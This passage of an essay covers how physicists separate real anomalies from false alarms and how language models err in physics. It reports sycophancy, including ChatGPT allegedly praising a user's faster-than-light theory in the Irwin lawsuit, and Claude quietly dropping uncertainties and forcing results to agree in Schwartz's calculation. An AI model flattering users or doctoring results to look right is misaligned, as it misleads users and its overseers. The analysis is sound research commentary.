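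Niels Bohr was ready to give up energy conservation for individual beta decays and keep it only as an average. This was reasonable, because nobody had tested energy conservation in single beta decays. In December 1930 Wolfgang Pauli suggested instead that an unseen neutral particle carried away the missing energy. If decays could gain or lose energy at random, as Bohr's idea allowed, some electrons should have exceeded the maximum energy that conservation permits, but later measurements showed a sharp cut-off. Pauli's particle, the neutrino, explained the cut-off and balanced the spins of the particles. Enrico Fermi used it in a theory that predicted the shape of the energy spectrum, and Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines detected it in 1956.

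That year Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen-Ning Yang questioned another conservation law. Conservation of parity means that the mirror image of any process can also occur. Two particles then known as theta and tau had the same mass and lifetime but decayed in ways parity conservation did not allow for a single particle. Lee and Yang reviewed the evidence and found that physicists had tested the law well for the electromagnetic and strong forces but never for the weak force, which causes beta decay.

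The earlier beta-decay experiments had measured quantities that are the same in the mirror image, so they could not have revealed a violation. A real test had to compare the electron's direction with the direction in which the nucleus spins. If θ is the angle between them, the number of electrons is proportional to

1 + A cos θ

and parity conservation requires A to be zero. Chien-Shiung Wu and colleagues cooled cobalt-60 to about a hundredth of a degree above absolute zero and lined up its nuclei with a magnetic field. More electrons came out opposite to the spin than along it. The effect reversed with the magnetic field and disappeared as the sample warmed up, as it should if the nuclei were responsible.

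*Precision Muon Physics* (Gorringe, 2026) describes how two other groups confirmed parity violation in the decays of pions and muons within a few weeks in early 1957. The asymmetry in the muon experiments was large, so the result did not depend on a few stray counts.

Richard Feynman had bet against parity violation at odds of 50 to 1. Two independent results with a likelihood ratio of 90 each would turn those odds into about 160 to 1 in favor of the violation. If a model had grouped parity with momentum and given the violation a prior of one in a billion, the same results would have left its probability below one in 100,000. The model would have committed the conformist failure because it ignored where the law had been tested.

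Bohr questioned energy conservation, and Lee and Yang questioned parity conservation, for much the same reason: nobody had tested the law in the kind of process they were studying. Experiments upheld energy conservation but showed that parity is not always conserved. When a law is untested in some kind of process, that can justify an experiment, but we can't predict the result from that alone.

### The missing solar neutrinos

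Starting in the late 1960s, Raymond Davis used a tank of about 380,000 litres of cleaning fluid in a South Dakota gold mine to detect neutrinos from the Sun. Occasionally a neutrino turned a chlorine atom in the fluid into radioactive argon, which Davis flushed out and counted. These neutrinos produced about one argon atom every two days on average, roughly a third of the number John Bahcall had predicted from a model of the Sun.

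The fault could have been in the experiment, the solar model or the theory of neutrinos, and many physicists suspected one of the first two. Davis added known amounts of argon to the tank and showed that the method recovered them. In 1969 Vladimir Gribov and Bruno Pontecorvo suggested that neutrinos change type on the way to Earth, which would mean that Davis's tank could not detect some of them. The idea required neutrinos to have mass, but the Standard Model treated them as massless.

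For about twenty years nobody else had a detector that could check the result. Then experiments using water and gallium also found too few neutrinos, and studies of sound waves in the Sun supported Bahcall's model. The Sudbury Neutrino Observatory in Canada explained the shortage in 2001 and 2002 by counting neutrinos of all types. The total agreed with Bahcall's prediction, but only about a third were still the type that the Sun produces.

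### Four false alarms

In September 2011 the OPERA collaboration reported that neutrinos from CERN, near Geneva, had reached its detector at Gran Sasso in Italy about 60 nanoseconds before light would have. Over 730 kilometres, that made them 7.4 kilometres per second faster than light. The result was based on more than 15,000 neutrino events and had a significance of 6 sigma. OPERA then repeated the measurement with much shorter bursts of neutrinos and got 62 nanoseconds. This ruled out a mistake about the shape of the bursts, but the repeat used the same clock.

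Physicists already had two strong objections. First, neutrinos from an exploding star 168,000 light years away had arrived within hours of its light in 1987, and at OPERA's speed they would have been four years early. This was not conclusive, because those neutrinos had about a thousandth of the energy of OPERA's. Second, Andrew Cohen and Sheldon Glashow calculated that neutrinos as fast as OPERA's should lose energy by creating pairs of electrons and positrons. Few should have reached Italy with more than about 12.5 billion eV, but the average energy of OPERA's neutrinos was 17 billion eV.

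In December 2011, while checking its timing system, the OPERA team found that a fibre-optic cable carrying the time signal was not fully screwed in. This made the neutrinos seem about 73 nanoseconds early. A second fault, in the clock's oscillator, shifted the result about 15 nanoseconds the other way. Physicists later confirmed the cable fault and dated it to 2008 by comparing the times at which cosmic-ray muons crossed OPERA and a neighbouring detector.

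Antonello, Aprili and colleagues (2012), in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the ICARUS detector*, used separate equipment to time neutrinos in the same beam OPERA had used, and found no sign that they travelled faster than light. OPERA's corrected paper, *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (2011), gives an arrival time compatible with the speed of light. So does OPERA's repeat measurement with a special beam (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2012).

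The N-ray false alarm came from relying on the human eye to measure brightness. The French physicist René Blondlot announced this new radiation in 1903, after judging by eye that it made faint lights slightly brighter. More than a hundred scientists, most of them in France, reported seeing its effects. In 1904 the American physicist Robert Wood visited Blondlot's darkened laboratory and secretly removed the prism that was supposed to spread the rays into a spectrum, but Blondlot kept reporting the same positions.

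Cold fusion conflicted with nuclear physics from the start. In March 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced at a press conference that a palladium electrode in heavy water was producing more heat than chemistry could explain. They attributed the heat to the fusion of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. In ordinary deuterium fusion, about half the reactions release a neutron, so one watt of heat should come with almost a trillion neutrons per second, but Fleischmann and Pons reported about 40,000. Some laboratories announced confirmations within weeks, but Georgia Tech withdrew its own after finding that its neutron detector was responding to heat. More careful experiments at Caltech, MIT and the Harwell laboratory in Britain found no fusion.

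The thrust claimed for the EmDrive shrank as the measurements improved. *An improved method to measure microwave induced impulsive forces* (2017) cites papers on the device dating back to a 2005 paper by its inventor, Roger Shawyer. Shawyer's first test device supposedly produced 16 millinewtons from 850 watts, or about 19 millinewtons per kilowatt. In 2016, a NASA group reported 1.2 millinewtons per kilowatt in a vacuum chamber.

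An earlier NASA experiment from 2014 had an inadequate control. The group replaced the cavity with an electrical load, measured the remaining force and subtracted it. *An Experiment About Parallel Circuit And The Lorentz Forces On Wires* (2015) points out that metal screws connected the cavity electrically to the balance, while a plastic fastener held the load. The currents could therefore take different paths in the two runs, and subtraction would not remove the magnetic forces on the wires.

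Martin Tajmar's group in Dresden had also measured small thrusts in 2015 while studying possible side effects. It later put a battery on the balance to eliminate the power cable, and redesigned the mounting so that thermal expansion would not look like thrust. By 2021 it had found no thrust. Its upper limit on any thrust was below the push of an ordinary microwave beam of the same power, and more than a hundred times smaller than NASA's 1.2 millinewtons per kilowatt.

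### How often measurements disagree

OPERA's 6 sigma should have made chance almost impossible, but an undiscovered fault is much more common than the statistics suggest. Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, collected 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities and compared each pair of measurements of the same quantity. The size of a disagreement is

z = |x₁ − x₂| / √(u₁² + u₂²)

where x₁ and x₂ are the two values and u₁ and u₂ their stated uncertainties. If the uncertainties were right and the errors followed the normal (bell-shaped) distribution, z would exceed 5 in about six pairs in ten million. In particle physics it did so in 2.4% of pairs, about 40,000 times as often.

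| Share of pairs that disagree by more than | 3 sigma | 5 sigma | 10 sigma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution | 0.27% | 0.00006% | Practically zero |
| Particle physics | 7.5% | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| Nuclear physics | 8.2% | 3.3% | 0.9% |
| Fundamental constants | 14% | 7.8% | 2.9% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 23% | 12% | 4.2% |

Some of the causes Bailey lists would have been hard to guess. Electric trains near Geneva disturbed measurements at CERN's LEP collider. A German measurement of Newton's constant differed from the accepted value by 50 sigma, and the team took eight years to trace this to a wrong assumption about one component. The recommended value of the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, moved by 6.5 sigma between 2006 and 2010 because of a mistake in a theoretical calculation. In another case, a new team checked every part of an experiment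 on Planck's constant and never found the fault.

Bailey suggests that researchers catch most large errors by comparing results obtained in different ways, but make few independent comparisons. This would explain why the chance of a disagreement of z sigma falls so slowly as z grows, roughly as 1/z^2.75 in particle physics. Even leading national laboratories measuring standard physical quantities probably disagree by more than 5 sigma about once in a thousand comparisons.

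These figures limit how strongly a 5 sigma result can support a real violation of a physical law. Suppose a real violation would certainly produce such a result, and faults produce one 2.4% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then about 42, and it rises only to 250 at 10 sigma. The normal distribution would give almost two million at 5 sigma. The estimate is rough because Bailey compared measurements with each other, not with laws, and physicists check a result more carefully when it contradicts a law. But faults would have to be far rarer for a 5 sigma result to be convincing against a prior of one in a billion.

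### Three recent cases

The muon's magnetism seemed for years to be a promising sign of unknown particles. It is about 0.1% stronger than the simplest quantum theory predicts, and physicists can measure and calculate this excess very precisely. The hardest part of the calculation is the contribution of particles affected by the strong force. Theorists used to infer it from experiments that collide electrons with positrons. *The hadronic vacuum polarisation contributions to the muon g-2* (Keshavarzi, Nomura and Teubner, 2018) used this method to obtain a prediction 3.7 sigma below the measured value. Fermilab then repeated the measurement with better equipment and confirmed the older value, and by 2023 the gap between prediction and measurement had grown to about 5 sigma.

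The gap closed because the prediction changed. In 2021 a group of theorists published a precise calculation of the strong-force contribution, based on the theory of quarks and gluons and done on a grid of points in space and time. Boccaletti, Borsanyi and colleagues refined it in *Hybrid calculation of hadronic vacuum polarization in muon g-2 to 0.48%* (2024). They used collision data for less than 5% of the total and came within 0.5 sigma of the muon's measured magnetism. Fermilab's *Final Report on the Measurement of the Positive Muon Anomalous Magnetic Moment* (2026) also finds the measurement fully compatible with a prediction based on such calculations.

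This leaves a conflict with the older collision data. For one part of the calculation, the result from Boccaletti and colleagues differs from KLOE's by 6.2 sigma, from BaBar's by 3.5 sigma and from the newer CMD-3 experiment's by only 1.3 sigma. Quanta Magazine's *Physicists Solve a Muon Mystery. Now, Old Results Don’t Add Up* (2026) describes the search for something strange in the old experiments. The Standard Model has probably survived because an auxiliary assumption was wrong, though nobody has shown exactly how.

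The second case concerns the W boson, a particle that carries the weak force. In 2022 the CDF collaboration, using data from an older Fermilab collider, published the most precise measurement of its mass. *Status of the W boson mass* (2025) puts the result 7.2 sigma from the Standard Model's prediction and adds that new physics could hardly explain why all the other measurements disagree with CDF. According to *Electroweak precision tests* (2025), CERN's CMS experiment has since measured the mass with similar precision, and its result agrees with the older average.

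By May 2026 the average W boson mass without the CDF measurement was 80.3625 ± 0.0077 billion eV. *The Higgs boson through the lens of electroweak precision data* (Fischer, Haller and colleagues, 2026) leaves CDF out because it lies almost 4 sigma from the rest. If all the measurements were sound, a disagreement as large as the one CDF introduces would occur about six times in ten thousand. The CDF analysis probably contains a fault, but the comparison alone does not show where.

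Dark energy is still an open case. The name refers to whatever is making the universe expand faster and faster. In the standard cosmological model its density is constant, which means that the ratio w of its pressure to its density is always −1. Cosmologists look for a change by writing

w = w₀ + w_a(1 − a)

where a is the size of the universe relative to today. Constant dark energy has w₀ = −1 and w_a = 0. DESI, an instrument on a telescope in Arizona, measures patterns in the positions of millions of galaxies. Researchers combine its results with the cosmic microwave background (CMB), radiation left over from the early universe, and with catalogues of exploding stars. *Breaking Free from the Swampland of Impossible Universes through the DESI Portal* (2026) lists how strongly each combination disfavoured constant dark energy:

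| Data | First release (2024) | Second release (2025) | After recalibrating the supernovae |
|---|---|---|---|
| DESI and CMB | 2.6 sigma | 3.1 sigma | 3.1 sigma |
| With Pantheon+ supernovae | 2.5 sigma | 2.8 sigma | 3.2 sigma |
| With Union supernovae | 3.5 sigma | 3.8 sigma | 3.3 sigma |
| With Dark Energy Survey supernovae | 3.9 sigma | 4.2 sigma | 3.3 sigma |

The highest figure fell from 4.2 to 3.3 sigma, but the three catalogues now agree much better with one another, so a fault in any single catalogue is a less likely explanation. But the rows are not independent, since they all use the same DESI and CMB data, and the second DESI release includes the first.

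Researchers interpret these numbers differently. *ΛCDM in a courtroom* (2026) still considers the evidence for a change convincing, while *Dark Energy in the DESI Era* (2026) stresses how much it depends on the choice and calibration of supernovae. *An E-value Reanalysis of DESI's Dynamical Dark Energy Signal* (2026) warns that retesting the same hypothesis with every release changes what a sigma value means. It also cites a Bayesian comparison that favours constant dark energy by a factor of about 1.8. The two measures can differ because the Bayesian one penalises the rival theory for all the values of w₀ and w_a that fit badly.

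News from the autumn of 2026 mostly strengthened the case that dark energy changes over time. *Scientists study 3,000 supernovas and discover that dark energy may be evolving* (Lea, 2026) reported that a new catalogue also supported this. *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reported that the final results of the Dark Energy Survey do not quite fit the standard cosmological model either. The astrophysicist Catherine Heymans said in *Dark energy could be fading* (Schilling, 2026) that she was "very convinced" the universe may be expanding differently than expected.

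Three sigma is still weak evidence if cosmologists make undiscovered errors about as often as particle physicists, whose measurements disagree by that much in 7.5% of pairs. But constant dark energy is a much less secure assumption than conservation of momentum. An AI model that finds signs of changing dark energy in these data should treat those signs as unexplained, and would have no good reason to keep adjusting its analysis to make w equal −1.

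### Features that separated the two groups

Each feature in the table was more common among the real anomalies than among the false alarms, but each has at least one clear exception.

| Feature | Real anomaly with it | False alarm without it | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| The effect keeps its size as instruments improve | Mercury's 43 arcseconds | EmDrive thrust | OPERA's 60 nanoseconds, with a better beam |
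| Independent groups replicate it | Parity violation | EmDrive thrust | N-rays, which over a hundred people "saw" |
| Nobody had tested the law in that regime | Parity in weak decays | EmDrive, which uses ordinary microwaves | Energy conservation in beta decay, which held |
| One explanation also fits other data | The neutrino | Cold fusion, with its missing neutrons | Solar neutrinos, at first |
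| The claimants look hard for their own errors | Davis's tests with argon | Blondlot's reliance on the eye | OPERA, which found its own fault |

A real effect should stay the same size as measurements become more precise, but so will an error from a constant fault, unless the improvement happens to affect the faulty part. OPERA's anomaly survived an improved neutrino beam because the problem was in the clock. Similarly, Fermilab's more precise measurement of the muon's magnetic moment did not remove a discrepancy that came from the theoretical prediction.

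Replication is more convincing when the second group uses another method and does not know what result to expect. Most of the people who reported seeing N-rays knew when they were supposed to see them. The experiments that confirmed parity violation used different particles and detectors. An anomaly can also be real even if nobody has replicated it. In 1928 Richard Cox and colleagues scattered electrons from radioactive decay and found an asymmetry that physicists later recognised as a probable sign of parity violation. Physicists had no theory to explain the asymmetry at the time, and hardly anyone followed it up.

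Physical laws are more likely to fail under conditions where they haven't been tested, but mistakes are usually more likely there too. OPERA's measurement was about ten times more sensitive than earlier ones with accelerator neutrinos, so it could have found something new, but it depended on a timing system that had to be accurate to a few billionths of a second. Bailey expects large errors to be more common in frontier measurements for this reason.

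Comparison with other data was the most useful way to tell good explanations from bad ones. It ruled out Hall's change to the law of gravity, even though that change matched Mercury's orbit, and it counted against OPERA's faster-than-light result before anyone found the loose cable. But this test can take a long time to give the right answer. In 1970, the solar neutrino deficit fitted neither the accepted model of the Sun nor the accepted theory of neutrinos, yet Davis's measurement was correct.

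The behaviour of the claimants is the least reliable of the five. OPERA's physicists were open about their doubts, and Le Verrier, who was right about Neptune, believed in Vulcan until his death. It matters more whether people arrange their work so that a mistake can show up. Fermilab's muon team hid the exact rate of its clock from the people analysing the data, so nobody could steer the result towards an expected value. According to the final report, the team settled three corrections to earlier results, including one for a sign error, before it revealed the new answer. A model can't easily hide the expected answer from itself, which is another reason to decide in advance what would count as a failure.

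None of the false alarms was both confirmed by a substantially different method and explained by a theory that correctly predicted something new. Parity violation soon met both conditions, while the anomalies in Mercury's orbit and solar neutrinos took decades to do so. Requiring both before calling a result a possible discovery would have excluded all the false alarms without discarding the real anomalies, as long as "unexplained" results stayed on record.

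### How hindsight distorts the list

This record makes anomalies look much more promising than they are. Physicists remember nearly all the real ones but forget most false alarms, because historians don't write about a bad cable that someone finds after two days. Suppose there were 5 real anomalies and 500 false alarms, and historians remember all 5 real anomalies but only 5 of the false alarms. Suppose also that a certain feature occurs in 80% of real anomalies and 20% of false alarms. Among the remembered cases, four out of five with this feature are real. Among all cases, 4 real anomalies and 100 false alarms have it, so only about 4% are real.

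The feature has a likelihood ratio of 4 in both calculations, and only the prior differs. A model that learned its prior from famous cases would start at even odds instead of 1 to 100. The priors probably differ even more for a model's own derivations, because it can produce thousands in a day and historians would record few of them.

Sound results that nobody published are missing from the record. Bailey found that physics measurements agree better with each other when they appear close together in time, which suggests that expectations or shared methods influence them. Researchers also check surprising results harder than expected ones, and some surprising results probably never get published. Nobody can count the discoveries lost this way, so we can't tell from the record how often physicists have dismissed a sound result because it contradicted accepted physics.

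Knowing how a case ended also changes how people describe it. They call Davis persistent and Fleischmann stubborn, though both defended an unpopular result for many years. A language model's training data usually includes these verdicts along with the facts, so a model that can tell Neptune from Vulcan in a test built from historical cases may mostly be recalling the outcomes.

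## Endorsing false breakthroughs and explaining away real discrepancies

Knowing how famous cases ended does not help a model judge a new theory or an unexpected reading. Current models misjudge both, endorsing theories that contradict well-tested laws and ignoring or adjusting unexpected results.

### Marks of crank physics

In the 1990s the mathematical physicist John Baez wrote the *Crackpot Index*, a half-joking way to score people who claim to have revolutionised physics. They get 5 points for each word in capital letters, 5 for each false statement they keep defending after careful correction, and 50 for announcing a revolutionary theory that makes no concrete testable predictions.

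Language models have made part of the index obsolete. A model writes calm, correctly spelled prose and neat equations, so a theory it has helped to write doesn't look like crank physics. Readers now have to rely on the items about corrections and predictions, which take much longer to check than the items about capital letters.

### The Irwin case

Jacob Irwin, a cybersecurity worker from Wisconsin, is suing OpenAI over conversations with ChatGPT about faster-than-light travel. Most public information about the conversations comes from Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint*, which contains allegations and quotes messages that Irwin's lawyers chose.

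According to the complaint, Irwin had used ChatGPT for two years, mainly for work. In April 2025 he began discussing quantum physics and string theory with it. On 18 May he told his mother that he had discovered a theory that allowed faster-than-light travel, which he called ChronoDrive. ChatGPT described it as "one of the most robust" systems of its kind ever proposed. When Irwin doubted that he could have made such a discovery, ChatGPT praised him more. On 21 and 22 May he sent it 1,460 messages, about one every two minutes, day and night. He spent 63 days in psychiatric hospitals between May and August. In June a doctor diagnosed a brief psychotic disorder, "likely driven by AI and chatbot interactions".

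Steakin (2025) interviewed Irwin and his mother for the ABC News article *Lawsuit alleges ChatGPT convinced user he could 'bend time,' leading to psychosis*. Irwin said the conversations turned into flattery, then into grandiose thinking about his ideas, and finally into "me and the AI versus the world". His account fits the complaint, but both come from the same people.

An OpenAI spokesperson told ABC News that the situation was "incredibly heartbreaking" and that the company was reviewing the filings. The spokesperson said OpenAI trains ChatGPT to recognise distress and guide people towards real-world support. In October 2025, the company had said that an update reduced undesirable responses in such situations by 65% to 80%. In the statement, the spokesperson did not address whether ChatGPT had endorsed the theory.

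If the quoted messages are accurate, ChatGPT told Irwin that the theory had survived tests of its energy curves, feedback loops and relativistic paradoxes, because he had "patched or explained every concern". Passing these tests was almost no evidence that the theory was true, because none of those quoted compared a prediction with a measurement, and anyone can answer an objection by adding another assumption.

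### A published paper built on a model's idea

Experts can also accept a model's faulty idea. Stephen Hsu, a physicist at Michigan State University, published a paper in *Physics Letters B* in 2025. He wrote in a companion article, *Theoretical Physics with Generative AI*, that the paper's main idea came from GPT-5.

*Relativistic Covariance and Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics* (Hsu, 2025) examines whether nonlinear versions of quantum mechanics are compatible with relativity. The standard theory is linear because the Hamiltonian, which determines how a quantum state changes, does not depend on the state itself. In the 1980s, Steven Weinberg explored nonlinear versions in which the Hamiltonian does depend on the state.

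There are many ways to slice spacetime into successive moments, and relativity requires the predictions to be the same for all of them. If one moves a slice forward slightly at a point x and then at a distant point y, the state must therefore end up the same as in the opposite order:

[δ/δσ(x), δ/δσ(y)] |Ψ⟩ = 0

Here |Ψ⟩ is the state, δ/δσ(x) is its rate of change as the slice moves forward at x, and the square brackets stand for the difference between the two orders. GPT-5 suggested using this condition to test nonlinear theories.

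Oppenheim (2025), in *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence*, argued that the condition tests for something else. A Hamiltonian is local if its contribution at each point depends only on quantities at that point. These are the results for the types of theory that Oppenheim compared:

| | Local Hamiltonian | Nonlocal Hamiltonian |
|---|---|---|
| Linear theory | Passes | Fails |
| Nonlinear theory | Passes | Fails |

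Whether a theory passes depends on whether it is local, and linearity makes no difference.

Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski had found the real obstacle about 35 years earlier. Suppose Alice and Bob each have one of a pair of entangled particles, whose spins always turn out to be opposite. Bob's Hamiltonian contains the term

λ⟨Z⟩Z

where λ is a constant, Z is the spin of Bob's particle (+1 for up, −1 for down) and ⟨Z⟩ is its average in the current state. Up and down are equally likely at first, so ⟨Z⟩ is zero and the term vanishes. If Alice then measures her particle and finds it up, Bob's must be down. ⟨Z⟩ jumps to −1 and the term switches on at once, however far away Bob is. A theory with this term conflicts with relativity, but its Hamiltonian is local, so it passes GPT-5's test.

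Hsu's paper acknowledges that Weinberg's version passes if operations at distant points do not interfere with each other, but argues that nonlinear evolution would destroy this property. Oppenheim calls that step unwarranted. Diósi (2026), in *Comment on "Relativistic covariance and nonlinear quantum mechanics"*, also rejects it and shows that for a local Hamiltonian the extra terms cancel and the condition still holds. Diósi thinks such theories allow faster-than-light signals but still give the same predictions for every slicing, while Oppenheim holds that they violate relativity.

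Hsu replied under Oppenheim's blog post, *We are in the era of Science Slop* (2025). David Kaplan and Surjeet Rajendran had proposed a nonlinear theory meant to avoid the Gisin–Polchinski problem. Their theory fails the new condition, and Hsu suggested that the condition might be more powerful than Oppenheim thought. Hsu also thought the question deserved another look because proving that something is impossible in physics is notoriously hard.

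The theory's Hamiltonian is nonlocal, so by Oppenheim's argument it would fail even if it were linear. Kajuri takes a middle position in *AI's First Physics Paper*, arguing that the nonlocality in that theory is hard to see, so a test that exposes it could still be useful. But Kajuri also objects that in the late 1990s Charles Torre and Madhavan Varadarajan showed that evolution between arbitrary slices generally breaks down in more than two dimensions, even for the simplest quantum field. Hsu answered that their result concerns the total change between distant slices, whereas the new condition concerns tiny steps. Neither reply defends the step that Oppenheim and Diósi reject, so the critics have the stronger case on the main claim of Hsu's paper.

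Hsu had tried to catch mistakes by having one model propose ideas and another check them. This works badly if both models miss the same errors. Oppenheim asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro to review the published paper, and none of them found the error without a hint. When Oppenheim pointed it out, GPT-5.1 called the challenge "exactly the right one". According to *We are in the era of Science Slop*, models tend to respond similarly to a *Nature* paper on gravity and entanglement. They praise it and cannot find its mistakes even when told that there are at least two, but after reading a critique they agree that it is fatally flawed.

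The error in Hsu's paper may also have been harder to notice because the conclusion matched what most physicists already believed, that nonlinear quantum mechanics conflicts with relativity. That agreement makes the case much milder than ChronoDrive, which contradicted an accepted law. The Decoder's *Physicist Steve Hsu publishes research built around a core idea* reports that Hsu himself warned of the risk, comparing a model to a "brilliant but unreliable genius" whose mistakes even experts can miss.

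### How often models endorse false claims

Mathematics is a good place to measure how often models endorse false claims, because there is no doubt about which claims are false. *BrokenMath* (2025) altered competition problems to make their statements false, then asked models to prove them. The best model, GPT-5, accepted the false statement 29% of the time. Models did so more often when the original problem was too hard for them. The paper tested several remedies, which lowered the rate but did not bring it to zero.

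Suppose that a model produces a proof for 29% of false statements and 90% of true ones. Getting a proof then has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 / 0.29, or about 3. If a user's theory had a one in a million probability of being true, the proof raises it to about three in a million.

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a newer test, BrokenArXiv, whose false statements come from recent research papers. A model scores nothing if it claims to have proved the false statement, but gets partial credit if it admits that it changed the statement or could not finish the proof. Some models add an assumption or reinterpret a concept and call this "standard". In the cavity example, a model asked to derive a thrust might assume, without saying so, that some microwaves leak out. Its derivation could be correct but would describe a different device.

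Irwin's exchanges with ChatGPT went on for weeks, which a test with one question at a time cannot reproduce. The Decoder's *Spiral-Bench shows which AI models most strongly reinforce users' delusional thinking* describes a closer test by the AI researcher Sam Paech, made up of 30 simulated conversations of 20 turns each, in which another model plays a trusting, easily influenced user. The Decoder reported that in early results, GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 both scored above 86 for safety, while DeepSeek-R1-0528 scored 22.4. With differences this large, the problem must depend heavily on how developers train their models. However, a model could score well just by staying calm and recommending outside advice, so a high score does not show that it can find the error in a theory.

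*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "delusional spirals" for conversations in which the user and the model reinforce each other's behaviour.

### Why models agree

*Sycophancy* is the tendency to agree with users or flatter them regardless of merit. One cause is training on approval, in which people compare two answers to the same question and pick the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a scoring model, then train the chat model to score highly. If people slightly prefer answers that agree with them, the chat model learns to agree.

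Even a slight preference can have a large effect. Suppose that people choose praise over criticism with probability p. In a standard version of the method, training runs until it reaches the best balance between a high score and staying close to the original model. It then multiplies the odds of praise by

[p / (1 − p)]^(1/β)

where β sets the penalty for moving away from the original model. If p is 0.6 and β is 0.1, the factor is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A model that was equally likely to praise and to criticise before would now praise 58 times as often as it criticises. In practice, training usually stops before this point, and developers also reward accuracy.

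In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model Irwin was using, and admitted that the update had made the model "noticeably more sycophantic". The company later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The complaint alleges that withdrawing the update did not change how ChatGPT treated Irwin.

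Long conversations can make the problem worse. A model produces each reply from the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. If it has praised a theory twenty times, more praise fits the conversation better than a sudden retraction. Both the model and the user can easily mistake the earlier praise for evidence. Suppose someone counts each compliment as weak independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3. Twenty compliments multiply the odds by 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion. A theory with a prior of one in a billion would then seem more likely true than false, even though nobody had tested it.

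ChatGPT can also carry claims from one conversation to another. The complaint quotes a note in ChatGPT's saved memory that Irwin had made "multiple major breakthroughs, culminating in the invention of ChronoDrive". ChatGPT could then treat this as an established fact about Irwin in later conversations.

A model can be misled by its own text even if the user is sceptical. In the calculation Schwartz supervised, Claude could not find the error in its central formula because, as Schwartz put it, it was "fooling itself" into thinking the formula was correct. It fixed the formula soon after Schwartz told it which part was wrong.

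### Measurements after Millikan

Physicists were biased toward expected answers long before language models existed. In a 1974 talk, Richard Feynman described how measurements of the electron's charge changed after Robert Millikan's, which was about 0.6% too low because he had used a wrong value for the viscosity of air. In Feynman's account, each later result was a little higher than the one before, until they settled at the right value. He explained that physicists looked harder for mistakes when their number was well above Millikan's than when it was close to it.

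The real history was less gradual, with most of the correction coming in the 1930s, when X-ray measurements disagreed with Millikan's value and physicists measured the viscosity of air again. But the bias Feynman described doesn't require anyone to be dishonest. Suppose mistakes are equally likely to raise or lower a result, and a laboratory looks for them only when the result is surprisingly high. It will remove many of the mistakes that raise the result and keep those that lower it, so its published values will be too low on average.

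A language model has been trained on the accepted value of almost everything physicists have measured. It can also try a hundred adjustments to an analysis in the time a person needs for one.

### Results adjusted to look right

Schwartz's project concerned the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the spray of particles produced when an electron and a positron collide. At one point in its distribution, the Sudakov shoulder, the usual approximations give nonsensical results. Claude's task was to calculate a better prediction there.

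Schwartz asked for a plot with an uncertainty band that combined three sources of uncertainty. Claude decided that one of them was too large and left it out, then decided that the curve wasn't smooth enough and changed it. The plot looked excellent. After many cross-checks, Schwartz had a correct version that looked similar, so nobody could have found the problem by checking whether the plot looked reasonable.

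This is a conformist failure, but it could later cause a crank failure. If a theorist's uncertainty band is too narrow, an ordinary difference between theory and experiment can look like a violation of the theory.

Claude altered its work in other places too. When Schwartz questioned a term containing ln(3), it admitted it had been "masking the problem". When he asked it to verify its formulas, it produced documents with coefficients that did not appear in the paper. In one program it simplified a formula so far that a correction factor became 1, which made two results agree automatically. It also kept reverting to textbook conventions after Schwartz had it write down different ones.

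Schwartz tried several remedies. He told Claude in its standing instructions never to skip steps with phrases such as "for consistency", and to write "I don't know" if it could not show the calculation. He also asked it to keep checking until it found nothing new, because it tended to stop after one error. GPT and Gemini caught some of Claude's mistakes, but in a few cases all three models missed terms, and none could account for a stray log(4π). The field's standard cross-checks worked best. Claude did not know which ones to use, but once Schwartz named them, it ran each in about five minutes, and every one exposed errors.

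This is one physicist's account of a model from late 2025. Schwartz still estimates that Claude made the research about ten times faster, and the finished paper contains a new theorem.

### Evidence that agents collect and ignore

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) looked for such behaviour on a much larger scale, running AI agents more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight scientific areas. Some tasks had a well-defined procedure, such as setting up a molecular simulation. Others required the agent to form and test hypotheses, for example to work out which metal ions were in a solution by adding reagents and watching what happened.

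The researchers then examined a sample of the agents' written records, or traces. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label each step as a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence, a judgement, an update or a commitment to an answer, and mark how the steps connected. On 25 traces, these labels matched human labels 95.7% of the time.

| Pattern | Share of traces |
|---|---|
| The agent never changes a belief | 71% |
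| The agent obtains evidence and does not use it | 68% |
| The agent states a hypothesis and does not test it | 53% |
| The agent revises a belief after evidence refutes it | 26% |
| Several independent tests support one hypothesis | 7% |

Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* explains that these figures come from 619 annotated tasks, and that the 68% counts every task in which an agent ignored evidence at least once. The 26% is a share of all traces, including any in which the first hypothesis was right and needed no revision, so it does not mean that agents ignore three out of four refutations.

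Some of the ignored evidence was probably unimportant, since agents ignored evidence in 82% of traces on tasks with a set procedure and often did very well on them. They ignored it in 60% of traces on tasks that required hypotheses, which is more worrying because evidence should decide the answer on those tasks. On the hardest versions of two of these tasks, identifying ions and working out molecular structures, even the best agent scored below 60%.

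Ríos-García and colleagues also tested how much an agent depends on what is already in its history. Starting a run with the first steps of a failed attempt hardly lowered the success rate on tasks with a set procedure, so an agent can sometimes recover from a bad start. On tasks that required hypotheses, starting with steps from a successful attempt helped only if the agent received almost the whole solution.

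The three models in the study, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, are well behind today's best. The model mattered far more than the software around it, so newer models may behave quite differently. The rates would be easier to interpret if someone had annotated the work of human chemists on the same tasks.

### Answers that do not depend on the data

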